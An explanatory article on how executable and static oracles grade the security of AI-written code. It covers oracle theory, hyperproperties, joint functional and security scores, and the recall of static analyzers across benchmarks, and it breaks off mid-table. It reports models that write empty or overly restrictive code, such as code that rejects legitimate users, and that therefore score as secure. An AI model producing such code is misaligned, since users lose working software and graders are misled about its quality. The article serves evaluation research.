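# Executable oracles for grading whether AI-written code is safe

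## The oracle problem, and why security makes it harder

A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's behaviour on a test is acceptable. All testing needs one, even if it is just a person looking at a screen. AI models now write code faster than people can read it, so much of the checking has to be automatic. A grader is an oracle, or a combination of oracles, that scores code written by a model. Some graders inspect the source code, while executable graders run the program and evaluate its behaviour. A security grader must determine whether an attacker could make the program do harm. Some of the reasons this is difficult have been known since the earliest research on software testing, and others are specific to security.

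### The input and the verdict

A test can miss a fault in two ways. The tester may never find an input that makes the program misbehave, or the program may misbehave without the oracle detecting it.

Suppose a model has written a web shop where customers download their invoices by number, and the code never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. Hossain and Dwyer (2022), in *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics*, list four conditions for a test to detect a fault. The test must execute the faulty code, the execution must produce a wrong internal state, the wrong state must reach the output, and something must observe the output and judge it wrong. A test in which a customer requests her own invoice meets only the first condition, because the missing check makes no difference when the invoice is hers. A test in which she requests a stranger's invoice meets the first three,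 but the server returns a well-formed document and reports success. To detect the fault, the oracle must include information about who owns each invoice, and an oracle that checks only for crashes will pass the program.

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests executes, concerns only the first condition. Hossain and Dwyer point out that a test suite with no oracle can reach 100% coverage. They cite large studies in which the ability to find faults correlated weakly with coverage and strongly with the oracles.

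The term "oracle" goes back to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a 1981 text, Howden described an oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking output, such as a table, a hand-calculated value, a simulation or an informal statement of requirements. Michael Bolton, who quotes that text on the software-testing site DevelopSense, objects to its emphasis on correct output, because a program can return the right answer while silently sending the user's password to a thief. Bolton prefers to define an oracle as a means of recognising a problem. This definition suits security better, because the harm often lies outside the output that the tester meant to check.

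*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats a test as a sequence of stimuli and observations. A stimulus is anything that can affect the program, including its configuration and the contents of its database. An observation is anything measurable about the response, including running time and power consumption. The survey formally defines an oracle as a partial function from such sequences to true or false, which means it may give no verdict on some sequences. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) similarly limits what an oracle must provide. It must determine whether a given test should have passed on a given version of the program, which doesn't require a full specification.

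### Where a verdict can come from

Sometimes nobody knows what a program's correct output is. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable" and said people wrote them "in order to determine the answer in the first place". A tester can still catch some errors without knowing the right answer. DevelopSense gives the example of a cosine function that returns 4.2, which must be wrong because no cosine exceeds 1.

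The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling desired behaviour from undesired behaviour for a given input. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on the problem and sorted them by the source of the verdict.

A specified oracle (317 publications) checks a program's behaviour against a statement of what the program should do. One early system used an equation for a stack, a pile of items from which a program removes the newest first. Under the equation, adding an item and then removing one must give back the original stack, unless the stack was already full. An assertion is a small specification, a condition that a programmer writes into the code and the computer checks as the program runs.

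A derived oracle (245) bases its verdict on some other artefact, such as an earlier version of the program, an independently written second version, or the program's own behaviour on related inputs. For example, if a function computes eˣ, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either. This is a metamorphic relation, a rule that links several runs of one program.

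An implicit oracle (76) relies on knowledge that holds for nearly all programs. The usual example is that a program should not crash or overflow a buffer, which means writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data. But Barr and colleagues note that crashing may be the desired behaviour in a system built to find crashes.

The remaining 56 publications deal with cases where only a person can judge, such as when a tester reads the output and decides whether it makes sense. This research aims to save the person effort by giving them fewer tests to read or making the tests more readable.

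Most of these oracles are poorly suited to newly generated code. *Perfect is the enemy of test oracle* (2023) observes that software specifications are often missing or out of date. An earlier version of a program cannot serve as the oracle for new functionality because it lacks that functionality. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023), a paper from Meta, makes this point about regression testing, which compares a program with its predecessor. Human judgement is too slow for thousands of programs. That leaves the implicit oracle, which is automatic and takes little effort to apply, but *Perfect is the enemy of test oracle* adds that it can reveal only limited categories of bug. The Meta paper argues that going further requires knowing the intended behaviour as well as the actual behaviour.

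The 2015 survey does not cover verdicts from large language models because they hardly existed then. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a model writes an oracle or acts as one, and adds a category for verdicts based only on what the model learned in training. It judges an oracle by what someone could point to if its verdict were challenged. In just over half the studies, the oracle reaches a verdict without a specification. Such an oracle works on undocumented code, but leaves less to point to if its verdict is disputed. Oracles that a model derives from the code under test have a related weakness. They treat the code's current behavior as the standard, so they can catch later changes but will miss a flaw that was there from the start.

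### Why security is a hard case

"This program is safe" is a claim about every input an attacker could choose, but a test shows only one run. In the framework of *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011), a correct program behaves correctly on every test. One bad run therefore refutes the claim, while a good run shows only that the program behaved correctly that time.

Strictly, that holds for all testing, but in security an attacker can pick the inputs. Barr and colleagues call the distribution of inputs that a program receives in ordinary operation its input profile. Someone testing ordinary functions can concentrate on the common cases and tolerate a failure on one input in a billion. An attacker has no reason to follow the profile and is looking for the input that fails, which they can then send as often as the server will answer.

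No tool can close this gap in general. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, uses the theorem to argue that modern deployed software always contains more vulnerabilities to find. That conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Spring acknowledges that verification tools establish specific properties of specific types of system. Such proofs cover only the properties that someone has specified.

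#### The missing rule

Security requirements are hard to state because policies differ between systems and organisations. Spring adopts a definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". Spring's example is a DNS server, which translates domain names into network addresses. Answering queries from anyone on the internet is acceptable if the owner runs the server as a public service, but it violates the policy if the owner intends the server for a local network. An oracle that checks only the server's replies cannot determine which policy applies.

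There is broad agreement about many faults, and public catalogues record much of it. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of weakness, such as buffer overflow, while CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual vulnerabilities, each with its own identifier. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or script that demonstrates one particular vulnerability. It provides the input needed to test for that vulnerability, but someone still has to define what counts as success. The catalogues help less with rules specific to one application, such as which employees may see which invoices.

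The prompt usually leaves out the rule too. According to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), benchmarks for secure code usually give the model a functional task with no security requirements, then score the result with security tests that the model has not seen. In BaxBench, which runs real exploits against generated applications, the baseline prompt is called "No Security Reminder".

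It is reasonable for a benchmark to leave security requirements out of its prompts. A programmer should know without being told that a shop must not show customers other people's invoices, and a benchmark that spelled out every rule would no longer measure what happens when users forget to. But a failure is ambiguous when the prompt omits the requirement. The model may be unable to write the protection, or it may have left out something the prompt never called for. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* proposes supplying the applicable requirements as the model writes the code. It argues that one can then trace the remaining failures to the model's ability, gaps in the supplied requirements or the tests.

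*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) separates the two situations in another way. Its researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 generate the same web applications from prompts with and without a section of security requirements. One item asked for protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website gets a logged-in visitor's browser to submit a request the visitor didn't intend. Another asked for a limited lifetime on login tokens. Requirements this specific give a tester something definite to check, unlike a bare request for "secure code".

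Even experts may disagree about the rule. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* notes that software engineering is partly a social process, so one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. The paper then assumes agreement so that it can focus on its own subject. Most graders are built on the same unstated assumption, and two of them can return opposite verdicts on the same program even though neither contains a mistake.

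#### Properties that no single run can show

Some security rules cannot be checked from a single run, however good the oracle. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why. It models a run as a trace, the sequence of states the system passes through, and a system as the set *T* of all its possible traces. An ordinary rule is a set *P* of permitted traces, and the system obeys the rule if all its traces are permitted (*T* ⊆ *P*). Access control has this form, since it requires the requester to have the right to perform each operation. The shop with the missing check breaks such a rule, and one run with the wrong customer logged in is enough to show it.

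Not leaking a secret is different because it can't always be checked one run at a time. The classic formulation, noninterference, requires that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Whether a run is acceptable therefore depends on whether the system can also produce the same run with the high-clearance commands deleted. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no fixed rule for which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A system that always outputs the secret bit violates this policy, yet each of its runs is also a possible run of the first system. An oracle that judges runs one at a time and accepts every run of the first system must therefore accept the second system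 too.

A policy of this kind is a hyperproperty, which is a set *H* of permitted systems, each represented as a set of traces. A system with trace set *T* satisfies the policy if *T* ∈ *H*. For several confidentiality policies, a tester must compare two runs to expose a violation. Observational determinism, for example, requires that two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. Suppose the same failed login is tried on two copies of a website, and the username has an account on only one of them. Each reply may look harmless by itself, but if the replies differ, an outsider can tell which usernames have accounts.

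Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k*-safety if at most *k* finite traces are enough to show any violation. They prove that checking such a rule on a system is equivalent to checking an ordinary rule on *k* copies of the system side by side. An executable oracle can therefore test for some leaks if the tester arranges the runs in pairs and the oracle compares them. In the 2015 survey's terms, this is a metamorphic relation. Some other confidentiality policies can't be tested this way. Generalized noninterference requires that, for any two traces of a system, there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the publicly visible events of the second. No finite set of runs can refute that, because the missing trace might appear in a later run.

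Comparing runs is also useful for testing many security properties other than secrecy. In *Metamorphic Security Testing for Web Systems*, Mai, Pastore and colleagues (2019) catalogued 22 metamorphic relations that capture security properties of web systems in general. They used the catalogue to automatically detect 10 of 12 vulnerabilities in two widely used systems, including the open-source automation server Jenkins. The sample is small, but the result shows that testers can find some vulnerabilities without a specification for each application.

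### What the common graders rely on

Four kinds of tool do most of the grading of AI-written code, and they draw their verdicts from different places in the division by Barr and colleagues:

- A static analyzer searches source code for insecure patterns or data flows without running it, so strictly it falls outside a definition built on observed behaviour; its general-purpose rules come closest to an implicit oracle.
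- An exploit test attacks the running program and checks for a defined harmful effect, which makes it a specified oracle for that one effect, or an implicit one where the effect is simply a crash.
- A fuzzer runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for failures, and its oracle is implicit.
- A property-based test checks a rule on many generated inputs, and is specified or derived depending on whether the rule states intended behaviour or relates several runs or versions.

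Many approaches to vulnerability testing rely on an implicit oracle, according to *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (2022). Implicit oracles suit fuzzers especially well because a rule such as "do not crash" applies to every input, so a fuzzer can generate millions of inputs without working out the expected output for any of them. But a fuzzer with no other oracle will pass the shop that gives out strangers' invoices, because the shop never crashes.

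### The two errors

A grader that sorts programs into secure and insecure can wrongly flag a secure program or wrongly pass an insecure one. A "positive" result means that the grader flagged the program as insecure, just as a positive medical test indicates disease.

| | Grader flags the program as insecure | Grader passes the program as secure |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is insecure** | True positive | False negative |
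| **Program is secure** | False positive | True negative |

A false negative is insecure code that the grader passes, and a false positive is secure code that it flags. Papers on automatic security fixes often swap these terms, because they count a fix that the checker accepts as a "positive". Anyone who compares figures across the two literatures has to convert them first.

Recall is the share of insecure programs that the grader flags, and precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure. If a batch has 40 insecure programs and a grader flags 30 programs, 24 of them insecure, its recall is 24/40 (60%) and its precision is 24/30 (80%). Either figure alone can be misleading, because a grader could get perfect recall by flagging every program, or perfect precision by flagging just one insecure program.

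Testing theorists describe the same errors using the terms "sound" and "complete". An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct programs, which rules out false negatives, and complete if it accepts every correct program, which rules out false positives. An oracle that accepts every program is complete but catches no faults. Testers generally aim for completeness, according to Staats and colleagues, but sometimes miss it because the oracle is too strict, as when it expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334 in an application where the difference does not matter. Soundness is rare in practice because an oracle may observe only some of the outputs and miss faults in the rest.

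Even if an oracle judges every test run correctly, the grader can still pass an insecure program if no test contains an input that exposes the flaw. A false negative can therefore come from a missing input or from an oracle that fails to recognize the flaw when it occurs. Adding inputs helps only with the first problem.

Measuring either error rate requires knowing which programs are insecure. Barr and colleagues define the "ground truth" as an oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can have one except in the most trivial cases. Lacking ground truth makes recall harder to estimate than precision. One can estimate precision by examining the programs that the grader flagged, but recall also requires a count of the insecure programs that it passed, which its output doesn't identify.

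## Requiring that the code works before calling it secure

The web shop that gives out strangers' invoices would withstand any attack if it never started, refused every request, or had an empty download function. A grader that checks only security will call all three versions secure, though none of them can give a customer her own invoice.

### Code that is secure because it does nothing

Models sometimes write code that has no vulnerabilities only because it does nothing. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that CodeGen, a code-writing model trained for security with a method called SVEN, wrote only comments when it was asked for a web page that pings an address to see whether it responds. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite first wrote a function that passed all its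 unit tests but used unchecked outside input to create a directory. When the researchers reran the task with CodeGuard+, a technique that steers a model towards secure code as it writes, the model produced only the imports and the function's declaration.

Dai and colleagues then examined tasks where the model's original code worked but was insecure, and the code written with a security technique was secure but broken. For each of the four techniques they tested, the new code usually broke because it left out the vulnerable part without replacing it, which accounted for 60% to 92% of the cases.

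Code like this can inflate published scores. The security rate used to evaluate SVEN divides the number of secure programs by the number of distinct programs that compile. By that measure, SVEN raised CodeGen's score by 18 percentage points, to 72%. When Fu and colleagues counted every program and required it to be both working and secure, the score was 29%, 3 points higher than without SVEN. The security rate can also mislead because it counts duplicate programs only once. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure program once, the rate is 50%, although a user would get secure code one time in ten.

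The danger is greater with whole applications, because more of them fail to run. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that only 12.8% of the web applications that the open model Qwen2.5-14B wrote for BaxBench passed the functional tests. They did not report a separate security rate because it would have counted applications as secure when their exploit tests could not run. A judge that reads the code can make the same mistake. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reports that on two tasks in DualGauge, a benchmark that tests function and security together, the judge passed the code on every security test even though it never ran.

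### Four outcomes

Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, deal with this by fixing the order of the tests. Their benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 tasks based on real CVEs in 51 open-source projects. For each task they removed the vulnerable piece of code and described what it should do, without mentioning security. A model writes a replacement, and the grader builds the project, runs the functional tests and then runs a PoC. Each replacement gets one of four labels:

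- **Unbuildable:** the project does not build and start with the new code.
- **Incorrect:** the project builds, but at least one functional test fails.
- **Correct but exploitable:** every functional test passes, and the PoC has its harmful effect.
- **Secure:** every functional test passes, and the PoC runs to the end without that effect.

A program counts as secure here if it passes the functional tests and resists one proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit, though it may have other vulnerabilities. When six models saw only the file they were editing, 56.9% of their programs passed the functional tests. Of all the programs, only 12.6% were secure, while 44.3% passed the tests but were exploitable.

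One of the tasks comes from CVE-2021-20205, a flaw in how the image software libjpeg-turbo reads GIF files. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2021-20205*, describes a denial of service in which a crafted GIF makes the program divide by zero. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2021-20205*, the flaw is in the cjpeg utility, not the library itself.

One task asks for code that reads an image's dimensions and does not mention that they may be zero. The project's other image readers reject zero dimensions, but a model can copy that check only if its prompt includes one of them. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 extra code from the project, chosen by different retrieval methods. With four methods that did not retrieve the check, the model's code passed every functional test, but a zero-width GIF triggered the flaw in every run. A fifth method retrieved the project's Targa image reader,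 which contains the check. The model reproduced the check, and its code was secure in every run.

Both versions read ordinary images correctly, so testing with those images cannot show which one is secure. But a reader that rejects every GIF would pass the zero-width test just as the secure version does, so a grader needs to run both kinds of test on the same program.

### Three scores and a worked example

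A model may write a different program each time it gets the same prompt, so benchmarks often collect several programs per task. The standard functional score, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes the functional tests. Generating exactly *k* programs and checking them gives a noisy estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) instead generates a larger number *n* (200 in that paper), counts the *c* programs that pass, and computes

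pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* programs picked at random all fail. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Fu and colleagues added two scores that bring in security. If *s* is the number of programs that pass both the functional and the security tests, then

secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

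secure@pass-k = 1 − C(c − s, k) / C(c, k)

The joint score, secure-pass@k, covers all the programs and equals the secure pass rate when *k* = 1. The conditional score, secure@pass-k, covers only the programs that work.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for one task. Six work, and the exploit fails on three of those. It also fails on the other four, but only because they never start.

| Score | k = 1 | k = 2 |
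|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 6/10 = 60% | 1 − 6/45 ≈ 87% |
| secure-pass@k | 3/10 = 30% | 1 − 21/45 ≈ 53% |
| secure@pass-k | 3/6 = 50% | 1 − 3/15 = 80% |

A security-only score would be 7/10, or 70%, more than twice the secure pass rate.

The scores for *k* = 2 are higher, although the programs are the same, because only one of the two programs has to be good. These scores are useful to a developer who can tell which of the two is secure, but *k* = 1 is more relevant for someone who can't.

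Scores with similar names can have different definitions. The secure@k score in *SALLM* (2023) requires all *k* programs to be free of detected vulnerabilities but ignores whether they work. The joint score also goes by different names. It is called sec-pass@k in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) and FS@k in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026).

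### When self-criticism breaks working code

The joint and conditional scores can move in opposite directions. Patir and colleagues tested ways of getting safer code from GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks, each with functional and security tests. One method added a security reminder to the prompt. Another, called recursive criticism and improvement, asked the model to criticise its own code and then revise it. The model wrote one program per task.

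| Method | Works (pass@1) | Secure, if it works (secure@pass-1) | Works and is secure (secure-pass@1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 84.9% | 71.3% | 60.5% |
| Security reminder | 82.4% | 87.8% | 72.3% |
| Self-criticism | 59.7% | 95.8% | 57.1% |

Self-criticism ranks best of the three methods on the conditional score but worst on the joint score. The percentages correspond to 101 working programs with the ordinary prompt, 72 of them secure, and 71 working programs after self-criticism, 68 of them secure. The loss of working programs is statistically significant, but the drop from 72 to 68 is not. Self-criticism therefore broke a lot of code without producing more programs that were both working and secure, though the evidence doesn't establish that it produced fewer.

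Self-criticism did cut the number of correct but exploitable programs from 29 to 3. That matters if developers notice and discard broken code, because they might still use programs that work but are exploitable. Yu and colleagues use the share of correct but exploitable programs as their main measure of risk, alongside the secure pass rate.

*DeepGuard* (2026) legitimately uses the conditional score to separate a model's knowledge of security from its general ability to solve problems. But in a comparison like this one, the two figures describe different sets of programs. If self-criticism mostly broke programs that were already exploitable, the conditional score would rise even though no working program had become safer.

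Researchers also differ in how they score tasks for which no program works. Fu and colleagues give such a task a conditional score of 0. The percentages in *SoK* match the counts above only if one leaves those tasks out. With one program per task, Fu and colleagues' rule would make the conditional score equal to the joint score, so self-criticism would get 57.1% instead of 95.8%.

A security improvement can break the requested behaviour. In one task, the program had to run the command `ls -l`, which lists the files in a directory with their details. The risk was command injection (CWE-78), where an attacker's input becomes part of a command. After criticising its own code, Qwen2.5-14B replaced the command with a file-system function that listed the directory. This blocked the injection, but the program no longer did what the task required and failed the functional test.

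The other task involved encrypting messages with AES in CBC mode, which needs an unpredictable starting value for each message. The weakness to avoid was a predictable starting value (CWE-329). GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini replaced CBC with GCM, a more modern mode that also detects tampering. A developer might prefer GCM in a new system, but the benchmark decrypts messages as CBC, so it couldn't decrypt the new program's messages. Keeping CBC and making the starting value unpredictable would have satisfied both tests.

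### Partial credit

A strict joint score gives 0 to a secure program that fails one functional test out of ten, the same as it gives to an empty file. Dai and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because a developer may be able to finish such a program by adding a few lines. They propose a weighted score called SAFE:

SAFE@k = (1/k) × Σ secureᵢ × (exp(pᵢ) − 1) / (exp(1) − 1)

The sum runs over *k* programs. For each program, secureᵢ is 1 if the grader finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the share of functional tests it passes, and exp(x) means eˣ. An insecure program scores 0, while a secure one scores 1 if it passes every functional test, about 0.71 if it passes four in five, and about 0.38 if it passes half. Because the curve is exponential, each additional test a secure program passes adds more to the score than the one before.

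The choice of score can reverse a result. Dai and colleagues applied PromSec to GPT-4o on 1,201 difficult tasks. PromSec rewrites the prompt in response to warnings from a security scanner. Judging by SAFE, which rose from 10.7% to 12.3%, it brought the model closer to secure, working code. But the secure pass rate, which counts only programs that both work and are secure, fell from 4.0% to 3.5%.

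The value of the first kind of progress depends on how hard the unfinished programs are to complete. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, report SAFE next to a strict joint score but keep the joint score as their main result. They point out that SAFE assumes partly working code has value to developers, and that their study did not measure the effort of finishing it. SAFE also adds no information when a task has only one functional test, because the program either passes it or fails it. SAFE can also give some credit to a program that rejects every request, because that program passes any functional test that expects a rejection. Under the strict score, failing a single test rules the program out.

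An evaluation can also show partial progress without using weights. Liang and colleagues count how many programs are working and secure, working only, secure only, or neither. In one of their experiments on CWEval, models revised their code after seeing which tests had failed, and eight working programs stopped working. This loss did not lower the joint score, because none of the eight had been secure. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* takes a simpler approach and reports the functional, security and joint scores side by side.

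### What the functional tests must contain

These scores can detect code that refuses everything only if the functional tests include legitimate requests that the program must accept. The most useful of these requests resemble the attack. The tests in CASE-Bench cover typical and boundary inputs, including harmless inputs that follow the same path through the code as the PoC. Even so, code that denied every request failed all 145 tasks only after Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for six of them.

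Asking for secure code can make the code overly cautious. When Yu and colleagues added a general security reminder to the prompt, the share of secure programs rose from 12.6% to 13.9%, but the share that worked fell from 56.9% to 55.1% because some programs rejected harmless inputs.

Tests of access control need users with different rights. One CASE-Bench task is based on CVE-2022-2732, a flaw in the medical records system OpenEMR that let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. Some of the generated code required administrator rights to amend a record, which stops the attacker but also locks out clinicians who are entitled to make amendments. The functional tests catch this problem because they include such a clinician. Tests that used only an administrator account would have missed it.

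*Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) includes part of the security policy in its functional tests, which check that permitted roles can perform an action and that other roles cannot. CASE-Bench keeps security tests separate from functional tests, and its functional tests must pass on the original vulnerable code. A program without the permission check is therefore "incorrect" under the first design and "correct but exploitable" under the second. The secure pass rate is the same under both designs if the combined tests include the same checks, but pass@k and secure@pass-k can differ.

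Functional tests can also wrongly fail code for being secure. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* examined 23 DualGauge tasks on which the security score improved when the model received explicit security requirements. In 17 of them, the code failed at least one functional test. In 7 of those 17, it failed because it enforced a security requirement that the test did not account for, so the protection counted as a fault in the joint score.

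## Grading with static analyzers

The first benchmarks for the security of AI-written code graded it without running it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) lists four of them, three that use the analyzer CodeQL and one that uses its own detector. Newer benchmarks mostly run the code, but some researchers still rely on analyzers. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its main security score from CodeQL alone, and calculates it in the same way as the security rate that overstated how well SVEN worked.

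### From source code to alert

In the earlier task, a web page pings an address that a visitor supplies. The page is open to command injection if the program appends the visitor's text to `ping` and passes the result to the system's command shell.

An analyzer first parses the source code into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure. A call that runs a command becomes a node with branches for the function's name and each argument. The tree omits spacing and line breaks, so programs that differ only in layout produce the same tree.

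The simplest analyzers look for known patterns. Bandit, which handles Python, runs a set of security plugins over the code's syntax tree. Semgrep, which handles many languages, applies rules that resemble the code they match. One of its rules matches calls that start another program with the option `shell=True`, which passes the command to the shell. The rule doesn't check where the values in the command came from, so it can flag a call even if the program took them from its own fixed list.

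CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, can make that distinction. It stores the code in a database, and its rules are queries on that database. A typical query names the *sources* where untrusted data enters the program, such as a web request, and the *sinks* where that data could do harm, such as a shell command. The query must also specify which operations make the data safe. In a process called taint analysis, CodeQL follows each value from its source through assignments and function calls, and raises an alert if the value can reach a sink without passing through one of those operations. In the ping example, the path runs from the visitor's request through the joined text to the shell. If the addresses come from a fixed list, there is no such path, so CodeQL raises no alert.

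*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveys 246 security analyzers from research papers published through 2024. Of these, 169 analyze data flow and 40 match patterns, and some do both. 53 of the data-flow analyzers track data only within a single function, ignoring or approximating calls to other functions.

Static analyzers take little compute because they don't need a running program or test inputs. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) could therefore run Semgrep every time a model finished a line of code. The results are also repeatable if the tool and its rules stay the same, so Lunghi and colleagues froze their set of 225 Semgrep rules. Analyzers can also examine code that no test reaches, and they check rarely used code, such as a function that handles a full disk, in the same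 way as code that runs at every login.

An analyzer can also report no alerts because it could not parse the program. Lunghi and colleagues therefore had to discard candidate fixes that did not parse. A grader that treats "no alerts" as "secure" would have passed them.

### One rule and five programs

A rule describes how insecure code tends to look, but programmers can write the same mistake in many ways. In *CWEVAL*, which introduced the benchmark of the same name, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) show the consequences with one CodeQL rule and five short programs.

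Each program receives a web address and should redirect the visitor only if the address belongs to example.com. Otherwise an attacker could send out links that appear to lead to a trusted site but end up at a hostile one. The CodeQL rule flags programs that check only part of the address, by testing whether a literal string such as "example.com" appears anywhere in it, or at its start or end. It does not flag a test for an ending that begins with a dot, because ".example.com" can match only a genuine subdomain.

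| How the program checks the address | What is wrong with the check | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| The host name contains ".example.com" | The text may appear in the middle of another site's name | Alert |
| The host name ends with "example.com" | Accepts attack-example.com | Alert |
| The host name contains the text stored in the variable `DOMAIN` | As in the first program | No alert |
| The last two dot-separated parts of the whole address equal "example.com" | The text may come after another site's host name | No alert |
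| The last two parts of the host name end with "example.com" | Secure, according to the paper | Alert |

The first and third programs make the same mistake. CodeQL misses it in the third because the rule only matches text written directly in the comparison, and that program uses a variable there. It misses the fourth because that program tests for equality, which is not on the rule's list of comparisons. CodeQL can follow data through a program, but this rule only checks how a comparison is written.

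Peng and colleagues present the fifth program as a false positive, but the code as printed also accepts attack-example.com. The last two parts of that host name, "attack-example" and "com", together end with "example.com", so the alert seems to be correct. The example still shows how a rule can miss a flaw that differs only slightly from one it catches, but it is weak evidence about false alarms.

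### Checks that are not there

The shop that gives out strangers' invoices is missing a check. Its download function takes an invoice number from the request, looks it up in the database and returns the document. The secure version has one more line, which compares the invoice's owner with the logged-in customer. If the function passes the number to the database safely, taint analysis reports nothing, and no line matches an insecure pattern. To report the missing line, an analyzer would need information that invoices have owners.

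Some analyzers look for missing permission checks. In the survey by Hermann and colleagues, 24 papers mention access control, and their tools often check that a permission test comes before a sensitive operation. This works if the tool can recognize the project's sensitive operations and permission tests. But 240 of the surveyed papers describe tools with checks written into the analyzer's own code, which makes it hard for users to specify those operations and tests.

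Analyzers also have trouble with behaviour that depends on the running system. A program may generate new code as it runs, or load a function whose name it has just computed, so the source does not show what will happen. Of the 99 papers in the survey that discuss their tool's limitations, 21 mention these dynamic features and 52 mention approximations. For example, if a program stores one untrusted value in a list, an analyzer may treat everything in the list as untrusted, which leads to false alarms. The other 147 papers don't discuss limitations.

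### The early figures

In *SecurityEval Dataset*, Siddiq and Santos (2022) made an early measurement of how much analyzers miss in AI-written code. They gave 130 Python prompts, each targeting one of 75 weakness types, to GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, and InCoder, an open model. They then checked each program for the targeted weakness by hand, and separately with CodeQL and Bandit.

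| Programs with the targeted weakness | CodeQL | Bandit | Manual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 24 (18.46%) | 14 (10.77%) | 96 (73.84%) |
| InCoder | 20 (15.38%) | 12 (9.23%) | 88 (67.69%) |

CodeQL's recall on Copilot's code was at most 25% (24/96), even if all 24 of its findings were correct. The prompts should have suited CodeQL, since 36 of them came from examples in its own documentation. But Siddiq and Santos counted an alert only if it carried the CWE number that the prompt targeted, so some of the apparent misses may be vulnerabilities that CodeQL flagged under a related number.

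A year later, *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) reported a much higher figure. The team, at Meta, built a detector with 189 rules for 50 weakness types in eight programming languages. They tested it on 50 model-written programs per language, which they labelled by hand, and found a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%.

The two studies used different tools and chose their tasks differently. Bhatt and colleagues ran the detector on open-source code to find insecure lines, then turned each one into a task, either by giving a model the ten preceding lines or by having a model describe the code in words. They therefore used the same detector to select the tasks and to grade the answers. A model that continued the code in the usual way would often write something close to a line the detector had already flagged. Weaknesses for which the detector had no rule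 could enter the benchmark only by accident, so the 79% is weak evidence of how often the detector would miss them.

Bhatt and colleagues also used a standard for "insecure" that was closer to what a detector can find. They looked for coding practices that create risk in general and did not try to establish that a particular program was vulnerable.

The detector was meant to cope with incomplete code, but Peng and colleagues had trouble reproducing its findings. When they ran the benchmark's analyzer on 1,916 of its insecure samples, it flagged only 562. They blame syntax errors and missing dependencies in the samples, which are fragments of larger programs.

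### How the choice of tasks sets recall

A November 2026 study by Lunghi and colleagues shows how much the same analyzers' recall can vary between tasks. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs written by three models and counted a program as flagged if either tool raised an alert. They considered only programs that worked, and a separate oracle in each of three benchmarks determined whether those programs were secure.

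SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks based on a list of the 25 most dangerous weakness types, each with functional and security tests. Depending on the model, 62.0% to 87.3% of the working programs failed at least one security test. The static analyzers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those insecure programs.

On RiskyPy, which has 73 tasks, recall was 80.0% to 93.8%. RiskyPy includes only tasks that the weaker of two models could solve and for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged the stronger model's solution. SecEvalPlus had no such filter, and many of its weaknesses have no telltale pattern in the code.

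The third benchmark was BaxBench, with its real exploits. The published percentages for one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, correspond to the following counts over three runs:

| Benchmark | Insecure programs flagged (recall) | Secure programs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 9 of 215 (4.2%) | 3 of 132 (2.3%) | 75.0% |
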